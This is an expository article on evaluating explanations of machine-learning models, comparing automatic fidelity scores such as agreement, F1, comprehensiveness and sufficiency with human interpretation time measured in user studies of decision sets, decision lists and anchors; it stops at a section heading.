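# Fidelity scores and human interpretation time in the evaluation of model explanations

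## What a fidelity score measures and what it leaves out

Banks, hospitals and other organisations use machine-learning models that turn many inputs into one output, such as a loan decision or a diagnosis. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have developed methods to explain their outputs. In this field, an explanation is anything a person sees to understand why the model gave its output. It can be a rule, a set of weights, a sentence or a heatmap (an image coloured by how much each part affected the output).

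Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, so a developer has to choose among them. Developers usually base this choice on an automatic score, a measure of explanation quality that a computer calculates without human participants. Many of these scores measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Some papers call this faithfulness or correctness. Fidelity is worth measuring, but a person still has to read the explanation and act on it, and fidelity scores don't measure how long that takes.

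### A loan decision explained in two ways

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, illustrate the main forms of explanation with a model that decides on loan applications. One of their explanations is a rule: if the applicant is under 40, earns less than 30,000 and has no education beyond a bachelor's degree, the output is "deny". An 18-year-old with a high-school education and an income of 15,000 meets all three conditions. Another is a list of weights for the output "deny": age 0.8, income 0.0, education −0.2. Read this way, the applicant's age pushed the model strongly towards denial, education pushed slightly the other way, and income made no difference. (These are separate illustrations. As accounts of a single decision they would be hard to reconcile on income.)

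The list of weights is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its influence on the output. Two methods of feature attribution are common in the literature. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of one application, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which assigns each feature its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. The SHAP contributions must sum to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. In one of the survey's examples, the average output was 0.18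 and the output for one person was 0.79, so the contributions sum to 0.61.

Unlike a feature attribution, a rule applies only to some instances. The share of instances to which an explanation applies is its coverage. Bodria and colleagues ran a rule-finding method called ANCHOR on census data and obtained one rule with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.01, and another with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37. (The survey prints percent signs after these figures, but they only make sense as fractions.) The two rules have nearly equal precision, but the first is useless for almost everybody in the data.

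US regulation requires a lender that rejects a loan applicant to state its principal reasons. The official interpretation of the regulation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a requirement for fidelity to the lender's model.

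### Scoring an explanation as a classifier

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to treat the explanation as a second, simpler model and count how often its predictions match the original model's outputs. The evaluator does this on held-out instances, which are examples that were not used to build the explanation.

Suppose a lender tests the loan rule on 1,000 held-out applications. The rule predicts "deny" for anyone who meets its conditions. It makes no prediction for anyone else, so the evaluator usually assigns them a default prediction, here "allow". The numbers in this example are invented.

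| | Model outputs "deny" | Model outputs "allow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts "deny" | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| Rule predicts "allow" (default) | 90 | 660 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The rule applies to 250 of the 1,000 applications, a coverage of 25%. It matches the model on 210 + 660 = 870 of them, so agreement is 87%. That figure flatters the rule a little, because the model allows most applications anyway: a "rule" that predicted "allow" for everyone would reach 70% agreement and explain nothing. Precision and recall deal with this by looking only at denials. Precision is the share of the rule's denials that the model also denies, 210 / 250 = 0.84. Recall is the share of the model's denials that the rule catches, 210 / 300 = 0.70. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

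F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 0.70 / (0.84 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a method cannot get a high F1 from a very precise rule that rarely applies. The "allow everyone" rule catches no denials, so its F1 is zero. Researchers score written descriptions of features inside language models in a similar way.

This F1 is easy to confuse with the usual one, which compares predictions with the true labels. Here those labels would record whether each applicant went on to default. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants would default, and that 120 of them meet the rule's conditions. Against the true labels, the rule has a precision of 120 / 250 = 0.48, a recall of 120 / 200 = 0.60 and an F1 of 0.53. The rule matches the model fairly well but predicts defaults poorly. This is not a flaw in the explanation, because a faithful account of a model has to reproduce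 the model's mistakes. A rule that predicts defaults better than the model does loses fidelity whenever it is right and the model is wrong. Fidelity is also easier to measure, because the lender can run its model on anyone but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Feature attributions are harder to score this way. LIME includes a linear model that makes predictions near the instance being explained, and the evaluator can score those predictions. SHAP has no such model, so Bodria and colleagues trained a classifier on the summed SHAP values and scored that. SHAP's result therefore partly reflects the added classifier. The definition of fidelity that Bodria and colleagues use also compares the stand-in model with the original on the instances used to train the stand-in, which is an easier test than using held-out instances. Two papers that both report "fidelity" may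 differ in which kind of instances they use.

### Deleting features and watching the output

Other fidelity scores don't require a second model. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that matter, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. The deletion score removes features one by one, most important first, and tracks the model's probability for its original output. A faster drop is better. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features back in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

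Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are simpler versions, which researchers use mostly for text. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original output on input x, and let R be the set of features that the explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's prediction depended on R. Sufficiency, confusingly, is better when it is low, because a low score means R alone kept the probability up.

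These two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, even though they look like two views of one property. Shanklin and colleagues built a small example to prove this and added a score called infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change that the weights predict and the actual change. Their model has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three feature attributions, taking the two highest-weighted features as R.

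| Weights for features 1 to 4 | R | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions ranks first on one fidelity score. The weights 12, 3, 2, 1 have zero infidelity because they exactly match the drops in the model's output when each feature is removed alone. They also have the worst sufficiency of the three, because keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1 out of 20. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone lowers the output only slightly, but removing both lowers it to 1.

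Fidelity scores can also disagree about which explanation method is better on real models. Bodria and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on two standard tabular data sets, with three models each. LIME beat SHAP on classifier-style fidelity in all six comparisons, for instance by 0.979 to 0.670 on German credit data with a boosted-tree model. They also computed a deletion-type score, the correlation between the features' weights and the effect of removing them. On that score SHAP beat LIME for every boosted-tree model on both data sets, by 0.43 to 0.34 in the German credit example. The size of SHAP's lead is uncertain because the averages cover only 50 records and scores vary widely between records (with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in that example). Still, a developer's choice between LIME and SHAP would probably have depended on which score they trusted.

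*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranked four explanation methods on one sentence from a film review, first by sufficiency and then by the fraction of words that one has to delete before the model changes its answer. LIME came last by sufficiency and first by the other score. The paper also tested six such scores by checking how often each ranked a real method's explanation above randomly assigned weights. Comprehensiveness did best, at about 76% of pairs, with sufficiency close behind. A score that checks only whether deleting the single top word changes the answer managed about 10% or less, largely because deleting one word seldom changes the answer, so the comparison usually ends in a tie. The test assumes that real methods are more faithful than random numbers, which seems safe, but it cannot show which of two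 real methods is better.

A model needs some value for every feature, so an evaluator who removes one has to replace it, perhaps with a zero, a blur or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on which replacement the evaluator picks. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that there is usually no true attribution to check against, so these scores give only a rough idea of how methods compare. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws on earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, in which the method that one score ranked highest was often the one that another ranked lowest, and recommends reporting several scores and how they disagree.

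Shanklin and colleagues take a more forgiving view of the disagreement, arguing that the scores test different claims, such as "the model depended on these features" and "these features are enough for the output." An explanation that only lists features could be making either claim, so they think the evaluator should choose the score that fits the use. This seems right, and it means that a statement such as "method A has higher fidelity than method B" is incomplete without the name of the score.

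### Why automatic scores dominate

Despite these problems, researchers often don't rely more on tests with people, and the obvious reason is that such tests are harder to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that even simple experiments with human subjects take time, money and ethical approval, which may be beyond what a machine-learning researcher can manage. By contrast, comprehensiveness, as Chan and colleagues computed it, takes five runs of the model per explanation. Anyone with the same model, data and settings can repeat the calculation, and a developer can rerun it after every change to a method.

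A better reason is that users cannot check fidelity for themselves. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe a hypothetical hospital model that bases its diagnoses on irrelevant details such as the patient's postcode. For male patients the explanations correctly show this, and doctors learn to distrust the model. For female patients the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, and doctors accept bad diagnoses. The misleading explanations are more convincing because they match what a doctor expects to see. Chan and colleagues make the general point that an explanation can agree with human judgement and still misdescribe the model. A survey of satisfied users would not reveal the error, but a fidelity score computed from the model might. Timing people instead of computing fidelity would be a mistake, because a short, false explanation may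 be very quick to read.

### Current practice and the use of size

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) is a careful evaluation without human participants. It compared 12 methods for explaining random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, across 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets. Each method replaces the forest with a simpler model, such as a single tree, a list of rules or a linear formula. For classification tasks, the study measured fidelity by how often the simpler model's predictions differed from the forest's on test data. This misclassification rate is one minus the agreement in the loan example. The study also reports an F1 score, but computes it against the true outcomes to measure how well the simpler model would predict on its own.

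No method was best on every measure. On the 39 classification data sets, a rule-extraction method called inTrees came closest to the forest's predictions on average. A method that selects the forest's most typical tree best matched the forest in which variables it used, but its predictions for numerical outcomes were comparatively far from the forest's. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest, and that one should also consider similarity of structure and the complexity of the explanation.

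The study addresses the reader indirectly, through complexity. Mairhöfer and colleagues call complexity "one surrogate for interpretability" and measure it by counting parts: splits in a tree, conditions in a rule, coefficients in a linear formula. In the simulated classification tasks, the most compact method used two to five parts and the typical-tree method used 25 to 76. Five splits probably take less time to read than 76. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the count is harder to interpret across different forms of explanation. One method often produced a full linear formula with no splits, which they counted as zero complexity. Another attaches a separate linear formula to every branch of a small tree, and they did not count those coefficients. The study does not show whether a condition in a rule takes as long to read as a coefficient in a formula.

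Three studies measured fidelity but not how long a person takes to read the explanations. Dai and colleagues use sparsity to measure how easily a user understands an explanation. Bodria and colleagues define complexity as the effort a user needs to comprehend an explanation, and they mention limits on the user's time, but their benchmark reports computing times. On census data with a simple model, LIME took about a tenth of a second and ANCHOR about two seconds. Mairhöfer and colleagues likewise use "runtime" to mean the processor time needed to build the explanation.

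### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three kinds, and researchers still use their terms. Each kind is more realistic and more expensive than the one before. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy, such as a fidelity score or the depth of a tree, without involving other people. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation while doing all or part of their actual job, such as doctors making diagnoses.

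The standard human-grounded task is forward simulation. A person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Human agreement is the share of instances on which the person's prediction matches the model's output. It corresponds to the 87% in the loan example, except that a person applies the rule instead of a computer. The two figures can differ because people misread rules, skip conditions, or rely on their own opinion of who deserves a loan.

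Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They also allow it when methods are still immature or human experiments would be unethical. By this standard, a count of splits is a sound measure of reading effort if someone has shown that explanations of that form take longer to read when they have more splits. They list the choice of good proxies as an open problem.

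### Interpretation time

Interpretation time is how long a person needs to read an explanation and act on it. Researchers usually measure it from when the explanation appears on the screen to when the person answers. It depends on the explanation, the task and the reader, and the acceptable length depends on the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside, where the user must understand the explanation quickly, with scientific work, where a user may be willing to spend hours.

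Researchers have measured interpretation time before. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an early user study of decision sets, which are groups of independent if-then rules. People understood them faster and more accurately than ordered rules. The study measured time but not fidelity, which was unnecessary to measure because the rules were themselves the model. Some later work combines people's answers and their speed into a single rate in bits per second.

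Fidelity scores, by contrast, have no place for time. For n held-out instances, a model f and an explanation e that predicts outputs, agreement is

agreement = (1/n) × (number of instances x for which e(x) = f(x))

Precision, recall and F1 come from the same table of matches and mismatches. The deletion-type scores use the model's output on an input and on altered versions of it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight fidelity scores, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in one general form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare, how to grade the model's response to each, and how to combine the grades. The form otherwise uses only the model's score, the instance and the explanation. None of these depends on who reads the explanation or how long they take to read it.

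The loan rule, for example, predicts "deny" for an applicant who is under 40, earns less than 30,000 and has no education beyond a bachelor's degree. The same rule could be written as "deny, unless the applicant is 40 or over, earns 30,000 or more, or has education beyond a bachelor's degree". The two wordings pick out the same people, so on the 1,000 held-out applications both give the same table, with 210, 40, 90 and 660 in its cells, and the same F1 of 0.76. Most readers would probably need longer for the version with "unless", and some would get it wrong. Counting conditions does not capture this difference either, since both versions have three.

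## Rules that are equally correct but take different times to read

A researcher can test whether people take longer to read one wording of a rule than another by showing them rules that are themselves the model. These rules match the model on every instance, whatever their layout, so differences in answer time come from how people read them. Three studies did this or something close to it, and all three timed people without computing a fidelity score.

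### Rules about what aliens eat

The most detailed of these experiments used decision sets, which are groups of independent if-then rules. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and recruited people online to use them. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) is a shorter, peer-reviewed account of the same experiment. The rules described aliens so that participants could not rely on what they knew about food or medicine. A machine-learning system had supposedly worked out which foods each alien likes in which circumstances (the recipe domain) and which drugs suit which symptoms (the clinical domain). The recipe domain was meant to feel low-risk and the clinical domain high-risk, but the logic was the same in both.

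The paper's simplest example has two rules:

- If calm, or nodding and sunny: spices, or vegetables and grains.
- If rainy and grumpy, or calm: dairy, or vegetables.

An alien nodding on a sunny day matches only the first rule, so it will accept a spice, or a vegetable together with a grain. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods count as grains.

One could also give each set of conditions a name. This longer version is invented, but it follows the way Lage and colleagues added concepts:

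- "Settled" means calm, or nodding and sunny.
- "Restless" means rainy and grumpy, or calm.
- If settled: spices, or vegetables and grains.
- If restless: dairy, or vegetables.

Both versions give the same answer for every alien. With the second, the reader has to find the right definition, remember the name and then find the rule that uses it.

Lage and colleagues varied three properties of the rule set, each in a separate experiment in each domain. To vary size, they used rule sets with 2, 5 or 10 lines and put 2 or 5 terms in the outcome part of each rule. They also varied the number of concepts, which they call cognitive chunks, using 1, 3 or 5 that were either explicit (defined once and then used by name) or implicit (written out in full wherever a rule needed them). To vary repetition, they made the features of the alien in question appear 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

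Each participant took part in one experiment and answered three kinds of question. Simulation questions are the forward simulation task described earlier: the person reads the observations about an alien and picks a recommendation that the rules allow. In a verification question, the screen shows a recommendation and the person says whether it would satisfy the alien. A counterfactual question replaces one observation with another, such as "hoarse" with "anxious", and asks whether that would change the answer. The size and concept experiments had 18 questions each. The repetition experiment had 12. (The shorter paper gives 15, but four levels and three tasks make 12.)

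The researchers recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told participants to put accuracy before speed. They kept only people who got a full set of three practice questions right, and they dropped another six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900.

### What slowed people down

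Lage and colleagues timed each question from display to answer. They used only the times for correct answers and subtracted each person's average so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. They then used regression to estimate the effect of each change. Each cell below gives the estimate for the clinical domain first and the recipe domain second.

| Change to the rules | Response time (seconds) | Rated difficulty (scale of 1 to 5) | Accuracy (log-odds) |
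|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 / +1.0 | +0.05 / +0.05 | +0.03 / +0.01 |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 / +1.6 | +0.12 / +0.12 | −0.14 / −0.12 |
| One more concept | +6.0 / +5.9 | +0.18 / +0.25 | −0.04 / −0.04 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −13.0 / −7.9 | −0.23 / −0.12 | −0.25 / −0.18 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 / +0.9 | +0.06 / +0.07 | +0.02 / −0.05 |

The number of concepts had by far the largest effect on time. Increasing it from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of lines from two to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. These are large effects, since the whole session averaged 19 minutes, or a little over a minute per question including instructions.

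Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when concepts had no names. They had expected the opposite, since breaking a long rule into named pieces is standard advice for clear writing. They suggest that definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer to work through one long line rather than two short ones. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

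Repetition had no statistically significant effect on time in either domain. I would not conclude from this that repetition is free.

The clinical estimate of 1.9 seconds per repetition is higher than the estimate for an extra line, but much less precise. Judging by its p-value, the true effect could be anything from a slight decrease in time to an increase of about five seconds.

The paper's text and tables label the two domains inconsistently. For example, extra lines have a significant effect only in the recipe domain according to the text, but only in the clinical domain according to the table. The same reversal occurs in several other places, so the labels are probably swapped in either the text or the tables. This hardly affects the conclusions, because every estimate for response time has the same sign in both domains.

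None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Even the largest estimate for adding something to the rules, −0.14 for an extra outcome term, would lower the odds of a correct answer by only about 13%. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so participants took longer on harder rule sets instead of making more mistakes. Their pilot studies support this explanation, because accuracy was much lower when participants had to answer quickly. Recording only right and wrong answers in the main experiment would have shown little difference between the rule sets.

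Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response time, which suggests that a researcher could ask people how hard an explanation was instead of timing them. However, Lage and colleagues point out that participants earned a fixed fee, so they earned more per minute on quick questions. People might have rated those questions as easy for that reason.

The type of question mattered about as much as the rules did. In the size experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were at most a quarter as high. An interpretation time therefore means little unless we know which task the reader was doing.

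### Why fidelity cannot determine time

Fidelity alone cannot predict the interpretation times in these experiments, because every rule set had perfect fidelity and the times still differed by 20 seconds or more. Some of that difference reflects content, since a rule set with five concepts gives the reader more to work through than a rule set with one. Comparing named concepts with written-out ones isolates the effect of presentation, because the content stays the same. The times in that comparison still differed by 8 to 13 seconds.

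The weak point in this argument is the small number of rule sets. Lage and colleagues wrote one for each combination of settings, so they compared only three sets with named concepts and three without. Each set had the same logical structure in both domains, and an awkward definition in one of them could have inflated the result. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants were also faster when the concepts were written out, by 15 seconds in one domain and 12 in the other.

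The experiments rule out using the fidelity score as a stand-in for reading time, but the two could still be related in practice. A method that adds rules to capture more of a model's behaviour will tend to produce explanations that are both more faithful and slower to read.

### Decision sets, decision lists and tables

The other two studies compared whole formats. The early user study mentioned in the previous section, from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), compared decision sets with decision lists, in which the word "else" connects the rules and each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. In the paper's example of a list, learned from medical records, the first rule assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and the second assigns depression to anyone at risk of it. A reader who looks only at the second rule will wrongly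 apply it to an older smoker who has a respiratory illness and is at risk of depression, because the first rule already covers that patient.

The participants were 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford who already knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list and answered 12 questions. Ten were true-or-false questions about whether partial information was enough to be certain of a diagnosis. The other two required a written description of all the patients to whom the model assigns a given disease.

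| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Accuracy | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written description | Accuracy | 81% | 17% |
| Written description | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Written description | Average length | 31 words | 121 words |

Students did better with decision sets on every measure, and unlike in the alien experiments, they were more accurate as well as faster. The true-or-false results are more useful here because the times for written descriptions include typing and cover only correct answers. If the students split evenly between the formats, only about eight descriptions of the list were correct. Students took between three and four seconds per word with both formats, so the extra time with lists went along with writing much more.

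The two models in this study were only approximately equal in correctness. They were built from the same data and predicted diseases about equally well, scoring 61 and 59 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But their rules differed, and the list had none for two rare blood cancers. A decision set also needs a tie-breaking procedure for patients who match several rules and a default answer for those who match none. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that 14% to 22% of cases across their data sets needed one or the other. Their printed example of a decision set shows neither, while the list ends with an explicit "else". If the students' version also left them out, part of the speed advantage came from showing less of the model.

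The third study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), tested decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules on inexperienced users. The task involved credit scoring, as in the loan example. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. Decision tables did best on accuracy, response time and users' confidence in their answers. A table, a tree and a set of if-then rules can all express exactly the same decisions, so a fidelity score could not have predicted this result either.

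### Counting rules and words

Researchers who want to take readers into account without recruiting any usually count the parts of an explanation, as Mairhöfer and colleagues did. For feature attributions, they usually count the features with non-zero weights. These counts have some value, since longer rule sets did take longer to read in the alien experiments, but they treat every part equally.

Adding one concept increased the time people took by about as much as adding five or six lines. The comparison is rough because the size and concept experiments had different participants, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The effect of naming concepts provides a second check. Rule sets with named concepts were three lines longer on average than those without, because they included the definitions. At the rate from the size experiment, three lines should add 3 to 3.5 seconds,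 but the observed difference was 8 to 13 seconds.

Rules with fewer terms can even take longer to read. If a concept with four conditions appears in two rules, writing it out in full each time takes eight terms. Naming it takes seven, because the definition contains the name and the four conditions, and each rule then uses the name once. People read the named version more slowly, even though it has fewer terms.

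Lakkaraju and colleagues' printed examples show the same problem between formats. The decision set has 7 rules with 18 conditions in total, while the decision list has 6 rules with 10 conditions, plus the final "else". The list is simpler on either count, yet students found lists slower and harder. The researchers anticipated this and counted lists differently, including in each rule's length the conditions of all the rules before it. By that measure, the average rule in the medical models had 3.2 conditions in the decision set and 8.5 in the list, which matches the order of the students' times. So a count can work across formats if it reflects what a person has to read to apply a rule, but designing such a count requires knowing how people read each format.

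The reading time added per line in one study can't be assumed to hold in another. In the 2018 experiment, each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times the later estimate. Studies of other models disagree on whether length makes a model harder or easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite one in which longer models were harder to simulate and three in which larger models could be easier to interpret. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) calls measures based only on complexity over-simplistic and proposes a survey that records people's answer times and mistakes instead. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) adds that relying on complexity can lead to models that are too simple to be accurate.

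The kind of complexity a designer chooses to count affects which explanations get built. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm penalises rules that overlap, meaning rules that apply to the same patients. Lage and colleagues treat this as much the same as penalising repeated terms, and argue that designers should worry more about length and new concepts. This seems to overlook a difference. Two rules can both mention age without ever applying to the same person, and when rules do overlap, the reader has to know how the model breaks the tie. The alien experiments did not test how much this slows readers down. Lage and colleagues' more general suggestion is sounder: if some kinds of detail are quick to read, a designer can add those to make an explanation more faithful without slowing people down much.

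### Limits of the evidence

The study used fictional aliens to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, but real users have plenty of it. A doctor does not need to look up "hypertension", so a named concept might save a doctor time, even though an unfamiliar one such as "settled" slowed participants by several seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result changes when the concept is familiar or when the rules use it more often.

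The samples are also unusual. More than half of the people recruited for the alien experiments failed the practice questions, so the estimates describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. The Stanford students were a small group with relevant training. Less practised readers would probably be slower and might be less accurate. The average times hide some of this because they exclude wrong answers, however long those took.

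The rules in the alien experiments were correct by construction. Methods such as ANCHOR extract rules from complicated models, and these rules are wrong for some instances. A reader who knows this may spend time checking them. Because fidelity was always at its maximum, the experiments cannot show how many seconds a given loss of fidelity would save.

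## Rules compared with feature weights

The value of a rule extracted from a complicated model depends on how quickly people can read it, how often it is right, and how many instances it covers. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) treats precision, coverage and human effort as three separate properties of an explanation. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) measures all three with students and compares the rule-finding method ANCHOR with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers.

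### How the method builds an anchor

An anchor is an if-then rule built around one instance. As long as its conditions hold, changing the rest of the instance almost never changes the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, a model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both words, the model will label it positive with a probability of at least 95%. If either word is missing, the anchor makes no prediction.

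The formal definition needs a way to generate altered versions of an instance. For text, the method swaps words for similar words of the same grammatical type. For a table, it keeps the columns that the rule mentions and takes the remaining values from another row of real data. Let f be the model, x the instance, A a rule that x satisfies, and z a randomly altered instance. Then

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

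coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. When several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage. Computing precision exactly would take far too many runs of the model, so the method estimates it from samples and requires

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the method has to be at least 95% sure that the rule is at least 95% precise.

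The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it samples altered instances that satisfy each candidate rule and counts how often the model's output stays the same. It samples most from the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, which reduces the number of model runs. It also keeps the ten best candidates instead of one, so an early mistake is less likely to spoil the result. Adding a condition never increases a rule's coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far.

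The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of x is an anchor, though a useless one. When the model is nearly undecided, the search returns a rule close to this. In the paper's example, the model's probability that a man earned more than $50,000 was only 57%, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

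### Where LIME's weights stop applying

A LIME explanation does not show how far from the explained instance its weights still hold. In the "not bad" example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which will mislead a reader who applies it to "not good". The reader also has to add up the weights to reach a prediction, whereas with an anchor the reader only has to check whether its conditions hold.

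The missing boundary also makes LIME hard to score automatically, because the evaluator has to assume when a reader would use an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of reader. The naive reader applies each LIME explanation to every held-out instance. The tuned reader predicts only when LIME's linear model gives a probability above a threshold. The researchers used the test data to choose a threshold that made the tuned reader as precise as the anchors. Real readers could not do this, and the threshold needed varied from 67% to 91%.

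The simulation used three tabular data sets: census records for predicting income, records of released prisoners for predicting rearrest, and loan records. Each cell gives the range across three models, in per cent.

| Data | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2 | 79.6–81.0 | 7.6–10.7 | 17.3–21.6 |
| Rearrest | 93.4–95.8 | 65.7–76.6 | 1.1–6.8 | 1.5–17.3 |
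| Loans | 96.7–99.7 | 77.0–80.2 | 16.6–28.6 | 5.4–12.2 |

Anchors had the higher precision in all nine combinations of data and model, partly because the method rejects rules whose estimated precision is below 95%. Tuned LIME covered more instances in five of the nine combinations, and anchors covered more in the other four.

### Students predicting the model's output

The 26 participants in the user study were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They did a forward simulation task on the income and rearrest data. Each student first looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for ten new instances. The student then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Students who used LIME on one data set used anchors on the other.

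The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about images. This part used two images, with 20 questions before the explanations and 20 after. Each student saw LIME explanations for one image and anchors for the other. The LIME explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

Ribeiro and colleagues told students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table below, precision is the share of the students' predictions that matched the model's. The last column, calculated from the published figures, multiplies precision by the share of instances predicted to approximate the share of all instances that students predicted correctly.

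| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Share predicted (%) | Seconds per prediction | Correct, out of all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 44 |
| Income | 1 LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 | 61 |
| Income | 1 anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 | 43 |
| Income | 2 LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 71 |
| Income | 2 anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 | 54 |
| Rearrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 | 53 |
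| Rearrest | 1 LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 54 |
| Rearrest | 1 anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24 |
| Rearrest | 2 LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 | 46 |
| Rearrest | 2 anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 43 |
| Image 1 | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Image 1 | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 41 |
| Image 1 | Anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 | 30 |
| Image 2 | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 21 |
| Image 2 | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 41 |
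| Image 2 | Anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 27 |

Students were faster with anchors in all six comparisons with LIME. The gap ranged from 3 seconds on the first image to 27 seconds on the income data with two explanations. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. Many students commented that applying anchors was easier than combining LIME's weights, a step readers can skip when LIME's output appears only as highlighted words.

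The timing comparison has some weaknesses. The paper does not specify whether "seconds per prediction" includes "I don't know" answers. If those answers are included, part of the anchors' speed advantage may come from students quickly noticing that a rule did not apply, since they declined to predict far more often with anchors. Students always made predictions without explanations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement when explanations were added. None of the anchors had more than five conditions, and a nine-condition anchor would probably be slower to use, since longer rule sets took longer to read in the alien experiments.

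The precision results are less consistent than the times. Precision was slightly higher with LIME on the rearrest data with one explanation and on the income data with two. The precision figures are also based on few predictions. If the students were split evenly between the methods, about 13 of them used one anchor on the rearrest data, and they made only about 32 predictions in total.

### Ranking by precision or by coverage

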